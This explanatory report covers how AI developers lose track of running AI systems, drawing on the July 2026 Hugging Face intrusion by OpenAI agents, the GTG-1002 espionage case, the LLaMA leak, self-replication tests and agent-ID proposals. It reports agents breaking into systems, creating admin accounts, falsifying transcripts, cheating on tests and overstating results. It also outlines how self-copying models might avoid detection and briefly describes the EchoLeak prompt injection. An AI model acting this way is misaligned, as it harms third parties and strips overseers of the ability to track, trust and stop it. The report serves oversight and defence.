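# How AI developers lose track of running AI systems

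## What a developer needs to know about a running AI system

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many copies of their models at once. Some copies answer customers, some write software for the company's own staff, and others take tests that measure what a new model can do. A developer loses track of a running AI system when it does not know that a copy exists, where it is running or what it is doing. This can happen without any theft. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, copies of the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its models were probably responsible.

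### From one file to many agents

A model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run it. Developers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint, so one model family may include many checkpoints that differ only in the last stage of their training. Copies of these files also accumulate. When OpenAI withdrew one family of research models in July 2026, it moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and then had to remove the copies still in their original research locations.

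An instance is one running copy of a model, working on one task or conversation. Strictly, many instances can share a single loaded copy of the weights on the same chips, but each has its own text to work on. An instance that only replies to questions is a chatbot. One connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, is an agent, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes as software that can perform tasks independently on a user's behalf. Developers start many agents at once as part of a workload, which is a job on a computer cluster, such as a training run or an evaluation (a test of what a model can do). In OpenAI's research environment, each run gets its own container, a closed-off working space with its own files and programs.

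An invented example gives a feel for the multiplication. A researcher wants to know how well a new checkpoint fixes software bugs, and she has an evaluation of 300 tasks. One attempt per task is a noisy measure, so she asks for four. That makes 1,200 agents. These agents may start helpers of their own, and suppose that one in five starts two. With T tasks, k attempts at each, a share p of agents that start helpers and s helpers apiece, the number of instances is

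N = T × k × (1 + p × s) = 300 × 4 × (1 + 0.2 × 2) = 1,680.

The researcher typed one command and would probably say that one evaluation is running. The cluster's job records show 1,200 containers, if helper agents work inside the containers of the agents that started them. The servers that run the model are handling 1,680 separate streams of text. All three counts are correct, but only the last is a count of instances, and it soon goes out of date. By the next morning, most of the agents have finished, a few hundred are still working on the hard tasks, and a colleague has started the same evaluation on a newer checkpoint. An inventory, meaning a current record of what is running, where, who owns it and how to stop it, has to be updated as these changes happen.

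Real evaluations are larger than the one in the example. ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running in July 2026, has 898 tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent staff to OpenAI afterwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that those experiments involved tens of thousands of agents, running on several models. Some agents ran for days, and new batches started while older ones were still working. OpenAI withheld some of the exact quantities, but even 20,000 agents would mean about 22 attempts at each task. OpenAI also trains its models to start a small number of subagents and divide work among them, so the helpers in the example are realistic.

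### Five things to know about an instance

A developer may or may not know five things about any one instance of an AI system: that it exists, where it runs, whether it is still running, what it is doing, and whether anyone can stop it. This is an unofficial working list for sorting cases. It is useful because a developer can know some of these things without knowing others.

A developer first needs to know that the system is running. By July 23, 2026, OpenAI's responders had reported shutting down every workload that used the research models behind the Hugging Face breach. On July 29, they shut down another checkpoint from the same family after finding it handling a little traffic. Someone at the company had presumably started it, but the responders, whose job that week was to find every copy, did not have it on their list.

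Knowing where a system runs includes knowing what it can reach, as well as which machine it is on. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models under test had a live internet connection by mistake, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic had launched the tests and knew they were running, but it was wrong about the environment they ran in. In one incident, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) covers roughly the same idea with the term "deployment context", which combines a system's intended use with the specific environment around it.

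Even whether an instance is still running, which sounds like the easiest of the five things to establish, can be hard to determine from records. When METR charted the July agents over time, the records for a large fraction of two batches stopped together early on July 12, although the batches had started at different times. METR could not find out why. The agents may have used up their budgets, someone may have stopped them, or the recording may have failed. OpenAI may well know which, but METR's investigators, with six days on the premises and more than a thousand records of individual runs, could not tell from the end of a record whether the agent had also stopped.

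A developer needs to know what each instance is doing. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to establish what its agents had done in earlier months, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. The company had the data all along, but evidently nobody had read enough of it at the time, since by autumn OpenAI was informing more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents.

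A stop button is little use against an action that finishes before anyone can press it. The clearest case comes from outside the AI labs. Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, was using a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He knew it was there and what its job was. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports his account that the agent deleted the firm's production database and backups in nine seconds, with a single command to the cloud provider, Railway. Railway recovered the data and added a 48-hour delay to such deletions so that people can undo them.

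### What the records reveal

A developer running thousands of AI instances cannot watch each one, so it learns nearly everything about them from records. Four kinds of records matter most.

The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to the machines of a cluster. It records each job, the account and machine it runs on, and when it starts and ends. This record is the natural place to check whether a job exists, where it is running and whether it has ended. It doesn't show what an agent does inside its container, and it never includes commands the agent runs on another company's computers. Helpers may not have their own entries either.

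A transcript is the stored text of one run, with the instructions, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), the commands it issued and the replies it received. It is the only one of the four that includes reasons for what the agent did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought clearly showed that it planned to cheat on a programming evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. They want developers to also keep system documentation and information about the agent's tools, because a transcript alone can mislead. For example, when an agent fails to fix a bug, it may have reasoned badly, or the software around it may not have passed on all the error messages.

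Transcripts can also be incomplete. Most of the roughly 1,300 that METR worked from lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and an unknown fraction broke off early. Roughly 7% contained commands that the agents had falsified, though every case METR found was a small and obvious trial. The transcripts were also extremely long, so the three investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators did not notice for some time.

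A network log records which address contacted which, when, and often how much data passed between them. It can show that something is reaching places it should not, but it is poor at showing who is behind the traffic. Hugging Face, the target of the July breach, could identify many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (closed computing environments), but wrote that it did not know which language model was responsible, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

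An access credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use a service. If every instance has its own credential and the service logs which one each request used, the developer can trace each request to one instance and cut that instance off from the service by cancelling its credential. OpenAI had by design given many research workloads the same credential for its internal store of software packages, so a request under that credential showed little more than that some workload had used the store. The company removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. In ITPro's article on the PocketOS case, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point argues that every agent needs a separate account and a real-time audit trail. Security firms have an interest in saying so, but the need for separate accounts follows from how credentials work.

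### Three ways of losing track

Developers can lose track of a running AI system in at least three different ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others. This division is again provisional, and a single incident can involve all three.

In the simplest case, an instance is running but is missing from the developer's inventory. Such an instance is unaccounted for, as OpenAI's leftover checkpoint was between July 23 and July 29. The fix is a better inventory. Ordinary companies that use agents seem to have the same worry. In IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence, which sponsored the survey behind the article, calls the inventory "one of the biggest concerns everybody has".

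A developer can also have a complete and accurate record of an instance but no working way to reach or stop it. This control can be partial. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym evaluations soon after it began investigating an alert of July 19, but it did not halt all training and use of the main research model until July 25. In August it was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task. In the extreme case, a copy of the weights is on someone else's computers, and the developer may know exactly who is running the model but have no way to stop it.

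In other cases, a developer knows about an instance and can reach it, but nobody reads its activity. OpenAI had monitors that examined chains of thought well before July 2026, but it used them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents and much less on research workloads such as evaluations. Monitoring coverage is the share of running agents, or of their traffic, that a monitor examines. Detection lag is the time between an agent's act and the developer's learning of it, and low coverage tends to lengthen it.

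This scheme doesn't cover failures in which staff know about a run but misjudge whether to stop it. On June 27, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had a record and had looked at the activity, so no inventory or monitor would have corrected their judgement.

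### Losing track and losing control

Losing track of an AI system is a lack of knowledge about it, whereas loss of control is a lack of power over it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the OpenAI case in September 2026. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for situations where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own.

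Losing track of an AI system and losing control of it can happen separately. If a developer forgets about an instance that would still halt on command, it regains control as soon as someone finds the instance. The operator of Crane's coding agent knew about the instance but could not stop it in time.

Losing track of a system can lead to losing control of it, because people cannot stop a system they do not know is running. Before they find out, an agent that is doing something unwanted may collect credentials, create accounts or leave programs on other machines, and stopping the original instance is then not enough. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, as well as stop the evaluations. The reverse can also happen, since an agent that falsifies its transcript damages the record that people would use to find out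 what it did.

Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: the system has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. Poor records and unread logs are part of the environment, the condition a developer can change without retraining the system. In its brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Better knowledge would have helped with some of these failures but would not have fixed the network isolation. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that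 stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

Others use "loss of control" more loosely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, so it almost certainly used a lower threshold than the panel's. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each incident would meet the panel's definition only if OpenAI was unable to stop the system, or could have stopped it but did not know that it should.

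## Models in other hands: customers, leaks and open releases from 2023

Developers know most about models that run on their own computers and least about models that anyone can download. Customers use both, and there are several arrangements in between.

### Who runs the computers

A developer can observe its models best when people use them through its own app. When someone opens ChatGPT or Claude, the developer starts the instance on machines it owns or rents, receives every message and sends every reply. It can also refuse the next message or close the account.

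Business customers often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send text to a model and get text back. The model runs on the developer's side, but if it controls an agent, the commands it writes run wherever the customer's software is, so the developer may know little about where the agent is acting. Some of the developers' own products also work this way, including coding agents that run on the user's laptop. An API customer may also be a software firm with thousands of users, all of whom reach the developer through one account.

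Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell access to other developers' models. Customers sign up with the cloud company, which knows who they are. The developer sees only what its contract with the cloud company allows, which may be little more than the amount of use, which it needs to know to be paid.

Some buyers with confidential data, such as banks and government agencies, want the model on their own machines. The developer hands over the weights under a licence, and the customer then decides how many instances to run. The developer can build in an expiry date or have the software report back, but reporting back requires an internet connection. The customer may have wanted this arrangement so that the model could run without one.

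Finally, a developer can publish a model's weights. People can then run this open-weight model without an account, and the developer may never know that they are doing so.

| How people get the model | Does the developer know an instance exists? | Does it know where? | Can it see the activity? | Can it stop the instance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Yes | Yes for the model, not always for its tools | Yes, for as long as it keeps the text | Yes |
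| API | Yes | Yes for the model, usually not for its tools | Text in and out, within the contract's limits | Yes, by refusing requests or cancelling the customer's key |
| Resale through a cloud company | Often only as a usage total | Roughly, if at all | Mostly the cloud company's to see | Usually through the cloud company |
| Customer's machines | Knows of the installation, not of each instance | The agreed site, if the customer keeps to it | Only what the customer or the software reports | Only with a built-in lock, the customer's help or a lawsuit |
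| Downloadable weights | No | No | No | No |

The table shows what a developer could see under each arrangement, but developers often see less. Providers delete stored text after a set period, and some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps none. These terms vary by product and customer and change often, so the specific contract is a better guide than the table. The storage period matters most when a problem is discovered late. Suppose a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and learns that a customer's agent broke into a server six weeks ago. The provider may still have the account, the dates and the bill, but it no longer has the commands the agent used. If the provider had stored nothing, only an automatic check at the time of the request could have caught those commands.

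### What customer accounts revealed about GTG-1002

A 2025 espionage case shows in unusual detail what a developer can learn from its customers' accounts. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a hacking operation by a group that it named GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used instances of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It spent the ten days after detecting the operation working out how far it extended and banning accounts as it found them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities.

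Much of the evidence was in the pattern of use. At the peak, the accounts sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second, far too fast for a person. They also sent the model much more data than it wrote back. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was sorting through stolen information, since someone who wanted explanations would have received longer replies.

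Anthropic could also see how Claude and the human operator divided the work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it gives no formula for this figure, so it is best read as a rough judgement. In the example, the operator's share of the combined time was about 1 to 14 percent, which is similar to or a little lower than the 10 to 20 percent of the work that the estimate leaves for humans.

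So Anthropic could identify the targets, reconstruct the tasks and judge how closely people were supervising, all from text that passed through its own servers. But the operation had gone on for some time before anybody noticed it. The operators had posed as staff of security firms doing defensive tests, and their software gave Claude the attack as a series of small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself. The overall plan was in the group's software, which Anthropic couldn't see. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity was sustained. It doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

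The transcripts also did not reliably show what the attack had achieved. Claude often overstated its findings to the operators, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. A developer that counted every success reported in such transcripts would overestimate the damage, so Anthropic had to check which intrusions were real.

Anthropic says "we only have visibility into Claude usage", so it could not tell from the accounts whether the group was also using another developer's model. It found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks on to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not stop a hacker who is already inside a network and no longer needs Claude. Anthropic thinks its case probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because only the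 other developers can see that traffic.

Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag suspicious requests, and starting to prototype ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has since found many more groups to follow, and a catalogue entry for its September 2026 misuse report lists 37 numbered groups. The increase could be due to more misuse, better detection or both, and the number doesn't show how many groups the company missed.

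### The LLaMA leak

A group banned from a developer's service can switch to a model whose weights it already has, and no one will monitor its use. In March 2023, a leak made the weights of Meta's LLaMA available to anyone.

Meta had offered LLaMA to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Then a member of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download it. VICE called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers. Members of 4chan said they were running LLaMA on their own machines.

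Even before the leak, Meta probably did not know how many instances of LLaMA were running, because approved users had the weights and could start as many as their hardware allowed. But Meta had a list of those users and could have written to ask them. After the leak, the list no longer showed who had the model. The 4chan member had shared the file as a torrent, which means that people who download it also pass pieces of it to others, so no single server handles all the copies. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but it could not delete the file from strangers' computers.

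It is tempting to use the number of downloads as a substitute for the missing count. Many open-weight models are on websites that publish such a number. It counts transfers of a file, however, and the number of running instances depends on what people do with the file afterwards. Take two invented models with 1,000 downloads each. In the first case, 900 people never start the model, and the other 100 each use it for one hour a week. A week has 168 hours, so the average number of instances running at any moment is

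100 × 1/168 ≈ 0.6.

In the second case, one of the 1,000 downloads is by a hosting company, which copies the file to 50 servers that each handle 40 conversations at a time. That single download leads to 2,000 instances, but both models have the same published download count.

The download count can be higher or lower than the number of people who have the model. Software may download the same file every night, which inflates the count, while copies that colleagues share on a disk add nothing to it. People also compress models to fit smaller machines, or train them further, and publish the results under new names. Anyone counting LLaMA's running descendants would first have to decide which of these modified models still count as LLaMA.

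### Open releases in 2026

As of 2026, companies routinely choose to publish model weights, the kind of file that leaked from Meta. Alibaba, for example, has released Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A hospital can use an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can run experiments that a developer might not permit. Both uses depend on the developer not seeing what the model is doing.

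The drawback is that the developer can't correct a mistake once people have the file. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes this problem in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and they can switch off any separate monitoring model that came with it. If someone discovers a way around the safeguards, the developer no longer hosts the weights and so cannot patch the flaw. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. AISI sees some early promise in leaving harmful material out of the training data, so that users have less dangerous knowledge to unlock, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

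The cost of developing a model of any given ability has historically fallen fast, so keeping the best models closed would not remove the problem for long. AISI argues that strong safeguards on leading models give defenders time to prepare for a new ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. Even if nobody leaks anything, someone may later develop an unmonitored model that is as capable as a monitored one.

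Theft would have the same effect immediately, and the developer might not know about it. Whoever leaked LLaMA posted the weights publicly, so Meta soon found out. A criminal group or intelligence agency that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and so might a developer that discovered it. Public reports are therefore a poor measure of how often theft happens. The developer would have the best chance of detecting a theft while the weights were being copied, by checking its logs of who opened the weight files and how much data left its network. Its ordinary records would not include any copies the thief later ran elsewhere.

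### A model that copies itself

In all the cases so far, a person decided to run the model. Some researchers worry that a model could copy itself to machines nobody has recorded, without anyone deciding to run the copy. METR described such a scenario in 2024 and called it "rogue replication".

Copies of an open-weight model commonly run without the developer's knowledge. A copy that the model made itself would be new in having no human operator whom the authorities could find and question. If a closed model copied itself, that would also be a leak, since the weights would first have to leave the developer's machines.

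AISI has broken the problem into parts and tests them with RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. They cover four stages that a model would have to complete: obtaining its weights, obtaining computers to run on, installing a working copy there and keeping that copy running. Tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Testing the parts separately lets AISI see progress at one stage while another still blocks the whole process, without any model having to spread.

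Playtech's Romanian article *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that models managed some tasks in the first round of tests, including starting rented cloud computers. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept running reliably. AISI later compared models over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

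That is a large change in about two and a half years, but a 60% success rate on separate tasks is not a 60% chance of completing the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of getting through all of them would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

or 13%. The real figure could be lower, because the hardest stage may be far below the average and because keeping a copy alive is a task that never ends. It could also be higher for a model that can try again. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would give about a 75% chance of at least one success, although nine failed attempts would also leave traces for somebody to find.

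AISI says that models are unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that this is partly because they struggle to get and keep access to new computers. The institute also said that there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. RepliBench measures whether a model can do the tasks, not whether it would start them without instructions.

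In May 2026, Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, tested whether its agents could break into a computer, copy a model's weights and supporting software to it, and start a working replica that could attack the next machine. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within a year the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. In one run, an agent based on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder.

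The researchers made replication easier by telling the agents to do it, giving them the tools and pointing them at machines with deliberate security holes. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so the Claude agents were presumably installing another model and didn't have to get a closed model's weights out of its developer's systems. The experiment is good evidence that current models can break into a poorly secured machine and set up a model there, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Claude could copy its own weights out of Anthropic.

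Large models need powerful computers, which limits where a copy could go, so Anthropic tested whether models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could spread across cheap household devices. It published the experiments in October 2026. According to Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*, the researchers ran one model, slowly, across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes, and another small model set up AI processing on eight of nine types of hardware.

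Small models could do individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the full sequence. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that a larger model, GLM-5.2, and stronger models completed the sequence in tests where Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. However, these larger models needed separate computing infrastructure, so they could not have run on the devices they were spreading to. In what it called a rough estimate, Anthropic projected that small models might manage the whole process by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

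### Whether it has happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a model that copied its own weights to machines its developer didn't know about and kept running there. AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of test environments, but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes both from a full escape, which he called hypothetical on October 9. The agents in the July breach of Hugging Face, for example, acted on outside computers, but OpenAI could still shut down the models behind them. A few days after Sourbut's article, the Anthropic researchers William Zhou and Daniel Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

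Some rumours about rogue AI go beyond the evidence. In November 2026, after computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligent AI, and that he himself was 98 percent certain the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank.

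The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that none has occurred, because many companies and researchers are looking for unusual activity on their networks. It would be stronger evidence if developers had finished checking their own records, but OpenAI was still searching its data in autumn 2026.

### Would anyone notice?

Many security specialists think that a self-copying model would be noticed. It would need computers, money to rent them and a network connection to transfer a very large file. The file in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, published by the Albanian site Albeu and drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, reports that cloud companies generally want a payment method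 and sometimes proof of identity. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself, because of the resources it would need. He worries more about criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary hacking.

These obstacles are strongest for a large model that tries to run on rented servers. Playtech argues that server costs are not an absolute barrier, since an agent might use hijacked computers without paying, or a person might give it an account and a budget. In December 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission, though they did not report that it had copied itself.

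The 119-gigabyte file would take about 16 minutes to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second, so its size is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The transfer would stand out in a small office, but much less in a data centre that makes large backups every night, and least at an AI developer, where staff routinely move files of this size. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, told TechCrunch that unauthorised self-copying may be most likely in a place already set up to run powerful models. A copy there could run on existing machines at someone else's expense.

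Hardly anyone monitors the network traffic of household devices such as television boxes, so a small model could probably stay on one longer than a large model could stay in a company's data centre. At present, models capable enough to spread by themselves are too large to fit on such devices. Much of the disagreement about the near future is about how long this will remain true. Anthropic projects that models small enough to fit will become capable enough within months, but the trend behind this projection comes from simplified tests.

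Even a copy that someone notices may not be identified or stopped. A company that finds a strange process on its server may delete it as ordinary malware and never tell an AI developer. If the developer does hear of it, shutting down the original model may not be enough, because the copies run separately. Anthropic points out that there would be no central place to switch them off, and recommends better security on household devices, monitoring for unusual network traffic and isolating infected machines. Copies in several countries would need action by several governments, according to Palisade, and each government would first have to find the machines involved.

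## Proposals to identify, log and register agents, 2023 to 2026

A company that finds a strange process on its server usually can't tell which AI model is behind it, who started it or whom to ask to stop it. Since 2023, researchers and developers have proposed making agents easier to trace by giving them identifiers, having the companies that run them log what they do, and keeping a register of which agents exist.

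OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published in December 2023, contained an early set of such proposals. Yonadav Shavit and his co-authors suggested giving each agent instance a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, that links it to the person or company it acts for. The identifier might also include the data centre and chip the agent runs on, so that people would know where to stop it. They thought identification should stay optional in many settings, but that a bank, for example, could demand it before letting an agent move money.

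"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposed that the company running an agent and the owner of the hardware should also be able to shut it down, because a user may be unable or unwilling to stop a harmful agent. According to the paper, both might need to know roughly which agent jobs they were running to do this. OpenAI had therefore made a written case for an inventory more than two years before its responders overlooked a running checkpoint in July 2026. The paper also suggested that agents could "time out" at intervals until a person reviewed and reauthorised them. It only sketched these ideas and left open many questions about how to put them into practice.

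### What an identifier contains

Much of the later work comes from Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers, logs and automatic monitoring. The paper is mainly about "deployers", the companies that run agents for users, who are often the developers themselves. Its definition of a deployed agent includes agents that a company uses only internally, but most of its examples involve outside parties such as banks and online shops.

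*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an ID record could look like. The identifier is a string in two parts. All instances of one system share the first part, and the second part is unique to each instance. If the developer replaces or retrains the underlying model, the first part changes. If a user asks a chatbot to redo an answer and then continues both versions of the conversation, each version becomes a separate instance with its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.

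The rest of the record contains facts about the instance, or links to them. The paper tentatively suggests starting with the system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. *Visibility into AI Agents* has a longer list of possible entries, including the agent's goals, permissions, tools and user, and the company whose computers it runs on.

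The family links are useful when an agent creates sub-agents. In one of the ID paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents with several different AI companies. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the phone company, which stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. The paper acknowledges that the police might find them anyway through internet addresses, but more slowly. A user can also easily break the links by copying a conversation by hand into a new chat, which leaves the deployer with no record that one came from the other.

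### How the ID travels and who can read it

When an agent contacts an outside service, the deployer's software would add the ID to the request, for example as an extra line of text. GovAI's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary for general readers, describes a deployer sending a bank a unique ID when an agent makes a transaction. A user might see the ID by hovering over an icon in the chat window. Regulators and auditors are usually not part of the exchange, so they would get the ID from the bank or from stored records. Recipients need not all see the same details. A shop might learn only that a real person is responsible for the agent, while the authorities could identify that person.

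Anyone can type an identifier into a request, so the ID needs protection against forgery. Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the service, inventing an ID and claiming that a trusted company issued it, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature from the issuer protects against invented IDs. To prevent reuse of a genuine ID, the deployer has to bind it cryptographically to the particular agent's output. None of these measures guarantees that the information in the record is right. As of April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card.

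Existing credentials such as API keys partly serve to identify agents, but each key works with only one service, so it does not help anyone follow a misbehaving agent from a discussion forum to a search engine to a shop.

### Agents without an ID

The ID paper suggests that a service could admit agents that carry no ID but limit how many requests they make per minute. Such a limit would hardly affect a person but would restrict an agent trying to send thousands. The paper would reserve stricter requirements for cases such as large payments or contacting people by phone. *Visibility into AI Agents* also considers a firmer rule, under which banks would restrict access for any agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer.

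A missing ID is stronger evidence that an agent is malicious when more honest agents carry one. Suppose a service deals with a million agents, of which 1,000 are malicious and carry no ID. If half of the other 999,000 carry one, 500,500 agents have no ID, and only 0.2% of those are malicious. If 95% of the honest agents carry one, the share rises to about 2%. It reaches half only when 99.9% do. Blocking agents without IDs would therefore mostly affect honest users for a long time, which supports the proposal to slow them down instead.

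In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) include IDs in a larger plan. They compare an agent's ID to the number that an operating system gives each running program, which lets an administrator watch that program and restrict its resources. They also propose "agent channels", separate entrances to online services that would let a service shut out agents during an emergency while people kept using it. They leave open whether there should be a public registry of IDs.

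The paper raises concerns about relying on whoever vouches for the agents. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. The paper also notes that IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, so a company gains little by adopting them before others do. A developer's internal register doesn't have this problem, because the same company issues and reads the IDs.

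### Which logs to keep, and for whom

An identifier shows which agent acted but not what it did. OpenAI's 2023 paper proposed giving the user a ledger of the agent's actions, which is less of a burden than asking the user to approve each one. Chan and colleagues wanted logs kept by both the deployer and the owners of the tools the agent uses, such as a booking site. The deployer sees everything that goes into and out of the agent, while a tool's owner sees only the requests to that tool but may understand their effects better. They distinguished logging from real-time monitoring, which can flag a request without storing it.

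Ezell and colleagues gave the most detailed list in August 2025. They distinguish what should go into an incident report, which many people may read, from what a developer should keep and hand over only if investigators ask.

| Kind of record | For the incident report | For investigators on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | All prompts, outside text, reasoning, actions and outputs, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
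| System | The exact model and system version, public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Details of training and testing, and a log of changes for each new version |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and what it lets an agent do | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, how the agent got access and any errors |

The change log helps investigators check whether a recent update caused the problem. In serious cases, they may also need access to the same version of the model to reproduce the incident.

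EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what outsiders can't learn without these records. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public notices describe what could happen but don't include the logs or the model's reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway, and the two faults probably need different repairs.

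The paper recommends keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an investigation begins or when agents do risky work such as handling money. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was similarly to keep text for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. A developer can keep logs of its own evaluations for much longer, because they contain little or no customer data. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict conditions on which customers can choose to have nothing stored. Their recommendations were voluntary, although the EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.

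### Building an inventory and checking it

A log of an agent's actions is hard to use if nobody knows the agent exists. Developers can keep an inventory of agents the way warehouses track stock, by recording each one when it starts and later comparing the list with an independent count.

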